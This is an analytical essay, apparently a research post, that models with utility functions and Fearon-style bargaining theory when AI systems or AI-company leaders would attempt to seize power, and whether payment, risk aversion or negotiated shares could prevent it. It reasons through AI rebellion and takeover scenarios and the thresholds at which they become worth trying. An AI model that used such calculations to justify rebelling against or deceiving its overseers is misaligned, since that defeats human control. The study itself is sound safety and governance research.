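The AI can be far less risk-averse than this and still accept a deal. With an α of 0.000001, it is almost risk-neutral about ordinary gambles and nearly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001. The payment needed to prevent it from rebelling rises only to about $3.94 million.

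In either case, payment can prevent rebellion only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it put its chance of success at 52% and its chance of payment at 51%, no sum would be enough. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley, one of the paper's authors, gives the threshold for an AI that is already sure of wages with a present value of $800. Those wages have a utility of 0.9997, so the AI would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. The formula for p* gives the same threshold, with F = 0, W = 1 and S = 0.9997.

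These results are algebraic and hold for any agent with the assumed utility function and beliefs. Whether developers can give an AI such a function is an empirical question. They can train it only on small gambles, so the caution it learns has to carry over to a chance of ruling the world. Zhang, Okoroafor, Maltbie and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. According to Forethought, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones. But the model only answered questions about such stakes. One critic in the LessWrong discussion finds it somewhat implausible that the caution would persist in a severely misaligned AI, and Thornley says he isn't confident that it would.

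Forethought is more tentative about people, saying it is plausible that they seldom attempt world domination largely because they dislike gambling with what they have. It mentions this in passing to support a proposal about machines, and doesn't test it. The paper's utility function isn't evidence for the claim either, because it assumes constant absolute risk aversion, which Forethought calls a bad model of human preferences. People usually become more willing to risk a given sum as they get richer.

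Risk aversion is only one possible explanation for why so few people have tried to take over the world. Nearly everyone who has ever lived had no realistic chance of succeeding, so we can't infer their attitude to risk from their failure to try. Moral scruples or a lack of willing helpers could have stopped the few who had some chance. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to look at how people behaved when they had good odds and knew it.

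### Where the restraint fails

A ceiling on utility restrains a leader only if he is already fairly close to it. If the leader with $100 billion has constant absolute risk aversion with an α of 10^−11, his present fortune gives him 63% of the maximum utility, and p* is also 63%. With an α of 10^−12, p* is 9.5%, with 10^−13 it is 1%, and with 10^−20 it is one in a billion. His utility has a ceiling in all four cases, but the smaller α is, the more wealth he needs to get near it.

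His everyday behaviour would not show which of these men he was. With an α of 10^−13, he would value a coin toss for $1 billion at only about $12,500 less than its expected value of $500 million. An observer of his investments would think he had linear utility, and he might think so too.

An agent whose utility has a low ceiling can prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. That preference is convenient for an AI's owners, but most people would find it foolish in a person. If utility measures the good of the world rather than private wealth, someone near the ceiling would refuse a slightly higher risk however many additional lives it could bring, which is the timid option in Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma.

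The lower end of the curve also causes problems. Forethought describes an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, with an α of 0.01 and each red paperclip counting as minus one. No number of blue paperclips can give it a utility above 1, but 2,000 red ones have a utility of about −485 million. It would turn down a near certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of those 2,000 red ones. Forethought warns that an AI with this attitude to human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to avoid a small risk of something worse.

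Extreme caution about the fate of the world can thus be a reason to seize power. Suppose an altruist thinks that, if he does nothing, there is a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth 1. Under his own rule the future would certainly be worth 50. A failed attempt would raise the chance of the bad future to 15%. If he is risk-neutral he will never try, because the future without him is worth 90.1 on average. Now give him the function u = −1/v, where v is the value of the future:

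- W = −1/50 = −0.02
- S = −(0.9/100 + 0.1/1) = −0.109
- F = −(0.85/100 + 0.15/1) = −0.1585
- p* = 0.0495 / 0.1385, or about 36%.

Risk aversion makes a man who would otherwise never attempt a seizure willing to try at odds only slightly better than one in three. He accepts a much worse future on average to rule out the worst case.

Forethought argues that its AI would still cooperate in a comparable situation. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a rebellion with a 50% chance of success would reduce it to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but the AI can use its pay to soften the catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe it cannot soften is only 9.8%. The AI prefers to cooperate because a small gain matters enormously to it when its situation is worst. But a salary could hardly soften human extinction for someone who cares about humanity, so the argument gives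 little reason to expect the altruist to cooperate.

Utility may not curve for lives or power as it does for money. Each additional dollar adds less utility because people buy what they want most first, and some of their wants are easy to satisfy. An altruist who wants to prevent deaths has no obvious reason to value the millionth life less than the first, so his utility may be close to linear in lives, even if he is cautious with his own savings. (His concern for other people also raises S, as it did when the size of the future multiplied W, F and S alike.) Power might even have increasing returns. A ruler who commands 60% of the army has to worry about the rest, and may think complete control is worth far more than twice as much as half control. Over that range his utility would curve upwards and he would seek risk, even if he avoided it as an investor.

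### Buchak's alternative

In expected utility theory, all risk aversion must come from the curvature of the utility function. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person can also care about the risk itself. Such a person might value each additional dollar equally and still give extra weight to a gamble's worst outcomes.

For a gamble with two outcomes, Buchak starts from the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function r(p) instead of by p:

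F + r(p)(W − F).

When r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a 20% chance of improvement gets a weight of only 4%. She knows the chance is 20% but gives it less weight in her decision.

In the running example, an attempt with a 20% chance of success was worth 200, twice as much as abstaining. With r(p) = p², it is worth 40, so the leader abstains. To prefer the attempt, he needs p² to exceed 0.10, which requires a chance of success of at least 32%. For the leader with logarithmic utility, the threshold rises from 21% to 46%.

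With linear utility and a prize of $10^30, the threshold p* is still only about 3 × 10^−10. Squaring the probability makes p* fall more slowly as the prize W grows, but it doesn't stop the fall, so a leader who followed Buchak's rule would still need a limit on W to keep p* from becoming tiny.

Forethought prefers constant absolute risk aversion for its AI systems partly because theories like Buchak's violate one of the standard axioms of expected utility. Someone who violates such an axiom may be open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that she accepts one by one but that together leave her certainly worse off. Buchak rejects the axiom because it forbids people to care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across the possibilities. A money pump also requires several trades, so a leader with a single chance to seize power may never face one.

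## What sole control adds to a guaranteed share

In the examples so far, a leader who didn't seize power kept roughly what he already had. The head of a successful AI company might instead expect to become far richer legally, because he owns part of a firm whose products could multiply the world's output. For him, S is the value of a share in a much wealthier world, and seizing power would add only the difference in value between that share and the whole. Different groups may realistically end up dividing the future's resources, which is one of the main arguments of Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. For now, we assume the leader can count on receiving his share.

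How much he would gain by taking the rest depends on what he wants. Some preferences are *satiable*, meaning that limited resources can nearly satisfy them, while others are *insatiable*, meaning that more resources would always satisfy them better.

### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of enormous growth makes greed less attractive. In his model, two actors divide a stock of resources. Suppose the stock is 1 unit and each starts with half. If the stock is fixed, one actor can gain only what the other loses. If it grows, both can gain, and an actor must weigh how much more it would get by grabbing nine-tenths instead of settling for half.

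The table works this out with logarithmic utility, using logarithms to base 10, so that each doubling of resources adds 0.30.

| Total resources | Utility gained by taking half | Utility gained by taking nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1.5 (50% growth) | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 (thousandfold growth) | 3.00 | 3.26 |

With 50% growth, a greedy actor gains more than twice as much as one who shares, so Drexler still expects conflict. With thousandfold growth, greed adds less than a tenth to what sharing provides, and a fight could destroy all of it. No one has faced this choice before. At 3.5% a year, Drexler's figure for usual world growth, a thousandfold expansion would take about 200 years.

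The same numbers can be put as a gamble. A leader who now has 0.5 units is sure of 500 out of 1,000 if he makes no attempt. A successful seizure would give him all 1,000, and a failed one would return him to 0.5. With logarithmic utility,

p* = (log 500 − log 0.5) / (log 1,000 − log 0.5) = 3.00 / 3.30, or about 91%.

With linear utility,

p* = (500 − 0.5) / (1,000 − 0.5), or about 50%.

### What the argument rests on

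In every row of the table, taking nine-tenths instead of half is worth the same 0.26. Drexler admits in a note that logarithmic utility has this consequence at any scale, but he thinks most people who live on $100,000 a year would be much more eager to double that income than to double a windfall of $100 million. His argument therefore depends on the psychological claim that people judge the outcomes from their current position. It also requires them to face, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion.

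The head of an AI company may have to decide more than once whether to seize power. If his fortune doubles ten times over ten years, he can get used to each level of wealth before the next. By the end, when he owns half the world's wealth, he may want the other half as much as he ever did.

The 91% threshold depends on how much the leader loses by failing, not on this psychology, because the formula gives the same result wherever he stands when he decides. In the example, he loses the whole expansion if he fails, so the more the world grows, the more he puts at risk. If he lost only half of what he had, p* would be 50% with or without growth. If he kept 490 of his 500 units, p* would be about 3%.

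The size of the share matters too. The next table keeps the thousandfold growth and returns the leader to 0.5 units if he fails.

| Share he is sure of | p*, logarithmic utility | p*, linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 50% |
| 10% | 70% | 10% |
| 1% | 39% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.05% |

With linear utility, the threshold is close to the share itself, except when the share is so small that it hardly improves on his starting position. A guaranteed share of half the world is a generous assumption, since a founder who owns a tenth of a company that ends up with a tenth of the world's resources has 1% of those resources.

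### Comfort and long life

Even 1% of a vastly richer world would satisfy most of what people want for themselves. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) imagine an economy in which 5% of world output would give every human $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. World output would have to be 50 to 75 times larger, or about six doublings. They call values that a limited amount of resources can largely satisfy "resource-satiable". A leader who wants comfort, safety for his family and the best medicine would gain almost nothing from sole control that his guaranteed share didn't already provide.

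Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies the same reasoning to AI systems. It recommends that developers consider giving an AI system things it wants that are easy to provide, even if nobody intended it to want them, as long as it isn't caught behaving dangerously. Refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative relationship into an adversarial one. A government that threatens to strip a company leader of his fortune and standing may create the same problem by taking away what made it attractive not to seize power.

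Some selfish desires can never be satiated, though. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill point out that someone could value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. He could also collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to his own image. Few people today seem to have such desires, but more might if they could acquire galaxies.

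### Rank and power over others

*Positional goods* are goods whose value depends on having more than others do, such as being the richest person in a city. Growth that makes everyone a thousand times richer leaves their ranking unchanged, so it does nothing for a leader who cares only about his rank. Drexler thinks growth helps somewhat, because large differences in wealth become compatible with a high standard of living for all. A share can also satisfy someone who only wants to be first, as long as his is the largest, but it can't satisfy two people who both want to be first.

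A wish to rule other people is harder to satisfy with a guaranteed share. However large the leader's share, everyone else remains free to ignore him, and he may want to end that freedom. Drexler concedes that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic" for his argument.

One reply is that few people strongly want the extra power that sole control would bring. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people would prefer certain power over their own life to a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. This is weak evidence about a would-be ruler, because both options give power over one life on average, so anyone even slightly risk-averse would refuse the gamble. It also concerns typical people, while those who run large organisations have usually spent years seeking and competing for power.

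A strong taste for ruling can undo most of the restraint that Drexler hopes for, but a mild one changes little when the alternative is as good as a guaranteed half share. Suppose the leader with logarithmic utility and a half share values ruling everyone as much as one further doubling of his resources. This adds 0.30 to the value of success and lowers his threshold from 91% to 83%. If he values ruling as much as the entire thousandfold expansion, the threshold falls to 48%.

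### Moral aims that never run out

Some moral aims can use any amount of resources. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, would value a second galaxy full of flourishing lives as much as the first. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss digital minds that could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. Anyone who wanted to create as many such minds as possible, and do right by them, could always use more resources.

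For an altruist of this kind, a share leaves undone whatever the rest of the resources could have achieved. One might expect him to mind less if he approves of how other people will use them. To test this, let s be his share and let v be the value he places on other people's use of resources, as a fraction of the value of his own use. Control of everything is worth 1. If a failed attempt hands his share to the others without doing any further harm, then

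- W = 1
- S = s + (1 − s)v
- F = v

and

p* = [s + (1 − s)v − v] / (1 − v) = s(1 − v) / (1 − v) = s.

The value v cancels out because thinking better of other people's plans reduces what an altruist would gain by success and what he would lose by failure in the same proportion. With a 1% share, he would gamble on anything better than a 1% chance of success, whether he considers their plans almost worthless or nine-tenths as good as his own.

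His opinion of other people's plans matters once a failed attempt does damage. Suppose failure also destroys 5% of the value of the best achievable future. His threshold then rises from 1% to 34% if he rates other people's plans at 0.9, but only to about 7% if he rates them at 0.2.

If everyone came to the same moral conclusions after enough thought, v would be 1 and an altruist would gain nothing by ruling alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this will happen. Even two convinced utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. With advanced technology, each could pursue a very specific ideal, and the other might see almost no value in the result.

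### Trade between people with different values

The calculation above assumes that people use their shares independently, but people who want different things can trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes how people can trade because their moral views differ. In its main example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the exchange makes the world better.

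People with opposed views can also trade. Ord imagines two colleagues who are each about to give $1,000, one to a campaign for gun control and the other to a campaign against it. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

Trade could give an altruist far more than his starting share of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people have ordinary moral views and could make a near-perfect society, by their own standards, within the Milky Way. A small group of total utilitarians could then have every other galaxy the civilisation can reach. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted, even if one started with much less power than the other. If an altruist expected such a trade to bring 90% of the value of sole control, and a failed seizure to bring nothing, he would prefer to seize power only if his chance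 of success were above 90%.

Two groups can gain from compromise even when neither is easily satisfied. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of a dispute over wild animals between people who want to reduce the animals' suffering and deep ecologists, who want to leave nature intact. If the first group uses only the methods that disturb nature least, each side is guaranteed a value of 60, compared with an expected 50 from a winner-take-all fight. If victory is worth 100 and defeat nothing, the compromise raises the chance of winning needed to make fighting worthwhile from 50% to 60%. Such gains should exist whenever the two groups' values are not complete opposites.

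The gains from trade may be small, however, between two people whose goals are both linear in resources. If each knows exactly what he wants to build and needs every available galaxy for it, neither can offer the other anything worth more to him than the resources he would give up for it. A shared ideal doesn't necessarily help. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who think worship is supremely important but worship different gods. Either might strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other. Some linear goals are compatible. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could agree to create beings with plenty of both, but it would take luck for the most efficient way of achieving one goal to achieve much of the other.

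### When more of the same adds less

An altruist's goals don't have to be linear. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that grew out of joint work with Tarsney, sets out a moral view on which each additional copy of the same good is worth less than the last. He starts from the claim that a universe filled with identical copies of the single best life would be impoverished, although most theories of population ethics rank it above a varied one.

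MacAskill compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel in a dark room. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it. The first few experiences of a given kind brighten the spot most, later ones add less, and there is a limit to how bright it can get. Bad experiences light up a second wheel in the same way. The value of the world is the total light on the first wheel minus the total light on the second.

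In a simplified version, the wheel has nine cells, and a cell that receives x units of good experience has brightness x / (x + 1). One unit gives it half its maximum brightness and three units give it three-quarters. The total value of all nine cells can approach 9 but never reach it. Endless copies of one experience can light only the cell they belong to and its neighbours, so a world made up of them is worth less than 6.

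This can be applied to the leader with a half share. Suppose he would spread his resources evenly, so that each unit of resources adds one unit of good experience in every cell. With 0.5 units he produces a value of 3, with 500 units 8.982, and with all 1,000 units 8.991:

p* = (8.982 − 3) / (8.991 − 3), or about 99.8%.

An altruist who valued resources linearly would have gambled at 50%. One who accepts the Saturation View also has a reason to welcome other people's different tastes, since they could lead to valuable kinds of life that he would have left out. If he would fill the universe with his favourite kind of life, sharing might produce a better future than he could produce alone.

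How much restraint this provides depends on the size of the wheel. In the full theory, MacAskill proposes by default that each experience lights only a tiny part of it, and that value grows almost in proportion to quantity until there are very many similar experiences. If even the whole cosmic endowment would leave the wheel mostly dark, the altruist's utility is again nearly linear and the threshold is again near 50%. MacAskill also doesn't claim that anyone should accept the view outright.

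### Outcomes that a share cannot prevent

Some people care less about creating good things than about stopping terrible ones. A share gives its owner no veto over what others do with theirs. Someone who considers factory farming an atrocity could ban it in his own half of the galaxy while it continued in the other half.

Wealth might solve part of this problem. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mostly about people who want to eat meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor society she permits factory farming because it makes meat cheap. In a rich enough society she discourages it, however slight her concern for animals. They call the general hope *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity. When resources are abundant, whether powerful people are generous at all matters much more than how generous they are. But a ruler who enjoys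 humiliating people could also do it on an enormous scale with only a small fraction of a vast fortune.

Someone who abhors an outcome can also pay others to avoid it, as Victoria could pay people to give up meat. But paying is risky, because anyone who knows what she fears can threaten to do more of it unless she hands over her resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats could undo much of the benefit of trade. If a view gives more weight to bad things than to good ones, threats carried out with even a small fraction of the world's resources could destroy most of the future's value.

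The Saturation View is vulnerable in this way because the first bad experiences of each kind do the most harm. Suppose that, unless the altruist who needed a 99.8% chance takes control, other people will use 1% of all resources to cause suffering spread evenly across the wheel. That 1% subtracts 8.18 from the value of the future. Sharing is now worth 0.80, a failed attempt is worth −5.18, and success is still worth 8.99, so he needs only about a 42% chance of success. He would need an even lower chance if he expected other people to use more of their resources to cause suffering.

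### Whether altruists are more dangerous

On these figures, a leader with linear moral goals is easier to tempt than one with ordinary selfish wants. If each were guaranteed a 1% share, the moral leader would accept a 1% chance of success, while a selfish leader with logarithmic utility would need a 39% chance. But the moral leader has more reason to care about the harm a failed attempt would do to others, and he may gain more from trade. He might also believe that no one should rule alone. His low threshold comes from his goals being linear, so a leader who just wanted to own as many galaxies as possible would have the same threshold and none of these reasons to hold back.

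Most leaders probably have a mixture of wants, and the linear ones, where extra resources keep adding value, become more important as the world grows richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that once a person's selfish wants are nearly satisfied, he will spend almost everything he has left on a linear want, even a weak one. They don't assume that this want will be altruistic. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return, which suggests that great wealth alone doesn't make people generous.

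A small linear motive can therefore go unnoticed today and still determine whether a leader tries to seize power later. Suppose his utility is log w + 0.01w, where w is the amount of resources he controls. At his present 0.5 units, the second term is only 0.005, so he behaves almost exactly like someone with logarithmic utility. Now suppose the world's resources grow a millionfold and he is sure of 1% of them. If failure returns him to 0.5 units, purely logarithmic utility would make seizing sole control worthwhile only above a 68% chance of success. With the extra term, that threshold falls to about 1%.

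This affects when other people should make a deal with him. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that if people with such mixed preferences bargained now, they might be content with the goods they tire of quickly. Once they were very rich, they would already have those goods, and only more galaxies would tempt them.

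## Why a bargain should beat a seizure, and when it fails

A leader can get a share of a richer world only if other people agree to it and then keep the agreement. If they fear a coup, they have a reason to offer him something, and he has a reason to accept, because a struggle for power would harm everyone. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), the political scientist James Fearon raises the same puzzle about states. Both sides know in advance that a war will destroy lives and wealth, so they would both be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement it would end in. To explain why a rational leader would fight, we therefore need to show what stops the two sides from finding a deal they both prefer, as well as why the fight is worth the risk to him.

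Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. The fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

### The bargaining range

The same reasoning applies to a seizure of power. Let the whole prize be worth 1, and let p be the leader's chance of success. Let a and b be the losses that fighting imposes on the leader and the government, as fractions of the prize. If both sides are risk-neutral, the fight is worth p − a to the leader and 1 − p − b to the government.

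A deal gives the leader a share x and leaves the government with 1 − x. The leader prefers the deal if

x > p − a.

The government prefers it if

1 − x > 1 − p − b, or x < p + b.

Every share between p − a and p + b is therefore better for both sides than fighting. This is the *bargaining range*, and its width, a + b, is the total cost of the fight. If the leader has a 30% chance of success and each side's costs are 0.1, both sides prefer any share for him between 0.2 and 0.4 to fighting.

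A deal works by raising S, the value of making no attempt. In the running example, a cost of 100 raises the threshold p* from 10% to 20%, so a leader with a 30% chance of success would still go ahead. If the government offers him a deal worth 300, p* rises to 40% and accepting is the better choice for him.

Fearon's result requires three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it; the prize is divisible; and neither side prefers a gamble to getting its average payoff for certain. Fearon doubts that many heads of state have had such a taste for risk, though he mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

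### What a vast prize does to the range

Suppose the leader puts his chance of success at pL, while the government puts it at pG. He will insist on more than pL − a, and the government will concede less than pG + b. No deal is possible if

pL − pG > a + b.

The left-hand side is the leader's and the government's combined optimism. If the leader thinks he has a 40% chance and the government thinks it has a 75% chance of stopping him, their estimates add up to 115%, which is 15 points over 100%. They can still agree on a share between 0.30 and 0.35 if their combined costs are 20 points, but they can't agree if those costs are only 10 points.

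Fearon measures the losses from fighting relative to the stakes, so the same losses matter less when the prize is larger. In the table, a fight always takes 100 units from each side, and the true chance of success is 30%.

| Prize | Cost to each side | Shares both prefer to a fight | Disagreement that prevents a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% to 40% | Over 20 points |
| 10,000 | 1% | 29% to 31% | Over 2 points |
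| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 29.99% to 30.01% | Over 0.02 points |

No two people could be expected to agree about the odds of a coup to within 0.02 percentage points. When the prize is astronomical, almost any disagreement about them would prevent a deal.

This conclusion depends on the losses from fighting staying fixed while the prize grows. If a fight carried a 5% risk of human extinction, both sides would expect to lose about 5% of the future, however large that future was, and the bargaining range would not close.

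The failure of bargaining also depends on both sides being risk-neutral. If each side's utility is the square root of its share, the leader values a 30% chance of everything as much as a guaranteed 9%, and the government values its 70% chance as much as a guaranteed 49%. Both would then prefer a deal that gives the leader between 9% and 51%, even if fighting does no damage. They could reach a deal even if each believed it had a 70% chance of winning, since each would settle for just over 49%. A vast prize is therefore most dangerous when both sides value resources linearly.

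### Private information

Fearon doesn't think that disagreement about who would win explains a war by itself. Two rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, each must know something the other doesn't. (Real people also overestimate their chances for less rational reasons.) Both could gain by sharing what they know, but in Fearon's account they don't, because each side can do better by bluffing or hiding its strength.

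He gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew far more than Russia did about how much the Japanese army had improved, but a state that reveals such advantages may lose them.

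The head of an AI company would be in a similar position. He would know what his unreleased systems could do, while the government would know how closely it was watching him and which of its officers were loyal. The government could prepare for his capabilities if he described them honestly, and would have reason to disbelieve him if he exaggerated them to get a better offer. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but a German minister had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon argues that a signal is convincing only if a weaker or less determined party would hesitate to send it. States can send such a signal by mobilising troops, though this risks starting the war they hope to avoid. A company leader could prove his strength by breaking into a military network, but that would be a serious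 crime and might start the fight.

A government that doesn't know how strong the leader is may rationally risk a coup attempt instead of offering him a share of the prize. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1 and a fight lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. The government thinks there is a 10% probability that the leader is strong, with a 30% chance of success, and a 90% probability that he is weak, with a 5% chance. Only a strong leader would try to seize power, and a share of 0.2 would just satisfy him. If the government offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8. If it offers nothing, it keeps everything when he is weak and expects 0.6 when he is strong, for an average of 0.96. So it offers nothing and accepts a 10% risk of an attempted coup. It would offer 0.2 only if it thought he was more likely than not to be strong.

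A company's board has the same difficulty in a smaller dispute. It may not know whether the staff would follow the leader if it dismissed him, and he has a strong incentive to claim they would. The public knows less than either, and because millions of people can't negotiate as one party, officials have to bargain for them. Those officials may suffer little if the talks fail. Fearon's basic model leaves this problem out because it treats each state as a single actor.

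### Whether control of the future can be divided

Fearon's third possible cause is a prize that can't be divided. In 1870, France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which could hardly be shared. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the others, because the parties can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia bosses have also used lotteries to share out construction contracts between families.

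Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility is never the real obstacle. Suppose that only one side can have the prize, which is worth 1 to each, and that the leader would win a fight with probability 0.3. The two sides could draw lots with the same odds, which would be worth 0.3 to him and 0.7 to the government. A fight that cost each side 0.1 would be worth only 0.2 and 0.6. The obstacle is that whoever lost the draw could reject the result and fight anyway.

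In principle, people could divide much of the long-term future, including income, land and galaxies, in any proportion. But someone has to enforce the division, and whoever has sole command of the strongest military AI could take back everyone else's share. This makes supreme power hard to divide, even though the resources it controls are easy to share. A board can appoint only one chief executive, but it can also offer money, a veto or a board seat. The public might accept a very rich company leader, but asking people to draw lots for a dictatorship would be absurd.

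### Promises that a shift in power would break

Better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell points out that Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it became surer of what he wanted. Likewise, a government that discovered a company leader wanted to rule the world might conclude it had nothing acceptable to offer him.

Powell traces such failures to *commitment problems*, in which both sides would like a deal but one of them will later gain by breaking it. He derives a condition under which a change in the balance of power makes agreement impossible. To apply it here, suppose that the leader has a temporary lead. His chance of success is p today, but a year from now it will have fallen by Δ, because the government is building defences. The prize yields benefits worth 1 each year, and a fight would permanently destroy a fraction d of them. An attempt today is therefore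 worth, on average,

p(1 − d) per year.

After the change, the government will win a fight with probability 1 − p + Δ, so it could secure (1 − p + Δ)(1 − d) per year by force. Any promise to accept less than that would not be credible. The most it can credibly promise the leader is what remains:

1 − (1 − p + Δ)(1 − d) = d + (p − Δ)(1 − d).

It could also give him the whole of the first year's benefits, but one year counts for almost nothing if both sides care about the distant future. The leader will then prefer to fight now if

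p(1 − d) > d + (p − Δ)(1 − d)

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left-hand side is what he loses by waiting for his position to weaken, and the right-hand side is what peace would save. If a fight destroys 10% of the benefits, no deal is possible when his chance of success will fall by more than about 11 percentage points. Suppose his chance will fall from 40% to 10%. An attempt today is worth 0.36 a year, and the government can credibly promise him only 0.19. The government might sincerely offer him half the world, but he would have no reason to believe that it would keep its promise once he was weak.

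The same condition applies to a government that expects a company to become stronger. If the company's next AI system would raise its leader's chance of success from 5% to 30%, he can't credibly promise not to use that power, and the government has a reason to act against him first. A board that can dismiss him today but not next year faces the same choice. (Rival leaders can put each other in this position too.)

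A larger prize makes this problem worse if the costs of fighting stay fixed, because d becomes a tiny fraction. If d were 0.01%, a fall of just over 0.01 percentage points would be enough.

The condition requires the change to be fast as well as large, because a slow decline would leave time to hand over many years of benefits. In later work on bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, Fearon found that war need not occur if the stakes are divisible and each small concession changes the odds only slightly. One side gives way a little at a time, as in what the strategist Thomas Schelling called "salami tactics". A government could avoid a coup this way by handing its functions to an AI company one by one. Avoiding a fight would do little for the public if the company still ended up running the country.

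Powell adds that deterrence can also fail because it costs too much. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A government might similarly prefer one confrontation with a powerful company to the cost of guarding against it forever.

### How the model has been applied to AI

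The closest application of Fearon's model is *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, which considers a conflict between humanity and AI systems with roughly human-level power and their own goals. Goldstein argues that bargaining would be especially likely to break down in such a conflict. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a test of AI capabilities into a chance of military victory, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. AI systems might also become more powerful in sudden jumps, particularly if they could improve themselves. Some obvious things to bargain over, such as whether humans may switch the AI off, would themselves change the balance of power.

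These arguments apply quite well to a human leader who relies on AI. Outsiders would find it hard to judge what his systems could do, and a single new model could transform his prospects. He could also demand the right to keep developing more powerful systems, which would make every later bargain worse for the other side.

Goldstein's third argument applies less well to a human leader. He thinks wars stay limited partly because both sides recognise the same boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. He also thinks AI systems may have no cities or civilians to protect in return. A human leader has a body, a home and usually a family, and he understands the same conventions as his opponents. Goldstein also leaves out AI systems that are vastly stronger than humanity, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting. If a leader's AI gave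 him that advantage, he would be almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, so he would accept only a bargain that gave him nearly the whole prize.

In an essay for the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let one state conquer another that has well-protected nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to destroy or disable every hidden submarine, mobile launcher and buried warhead, and the defender could respond with decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon does not use his bargaining model in the essay.

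This makes world domination by outside force look much less likely than a successful coup at home. Nuclear weapons offer little protection against a coup, because a government can't sensibly bomb its own capital, and a usurper who captured the state would inherit its arsenal. Fearon mentions AI-enabled coups only in a footnote.

Fearon also doubts that even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the chance that a disarming first strike would work, because the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could test it in advance. A coup that depended on a long series of untested cyber-attacks would have the same problem. This uncertainty could widen the disagreement that prevents a deal, but it could also make everyone more cautious. Fearon suggests that if each side fears that the other has secretly broken into its systems, both may lose confidence in any complex operation.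 For example, suppose the leader put his chance of winning at 20%, the government feared it was 40%, and each would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. Any share for him between 0.1 and 0.5 would then suit them both.

### Why a company leader is not like a state

States recognise each other's right to negotiate over territory, but a company leader has no recognised claim to a share of political power, and threatening a coup to obtain one would be a crime. If the government gave him a share, others might make the same threat. Suppose the government would lose 0.25 of the prize by setting this precedent. In the original example, the most it would concede then falls from 0.4 to 0.15. He wants at least 0.2, so the bargaining range disappears.

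He may also be unable to bargain openly. A plot with a 30% chance of success while secret might have a 3% chance once the government knows about it. After subtracting 0.1 for what he loses by making the attempt, the secret plot is worth 0.2 to him and the exposed plot is worth less than nothing, so revealing it destroys his bargaining power. If his lawful prospects are worth only 0.1, he will make the attempt, even though both sides would have preferred a settlement that gave him 0.3. Even showing interest in an offer can be dangerous. In *Fighting rather than bargaining*, Fearon explains that when the other side can withdraw its offers, accepting one may reveal a willingness to take something worse.

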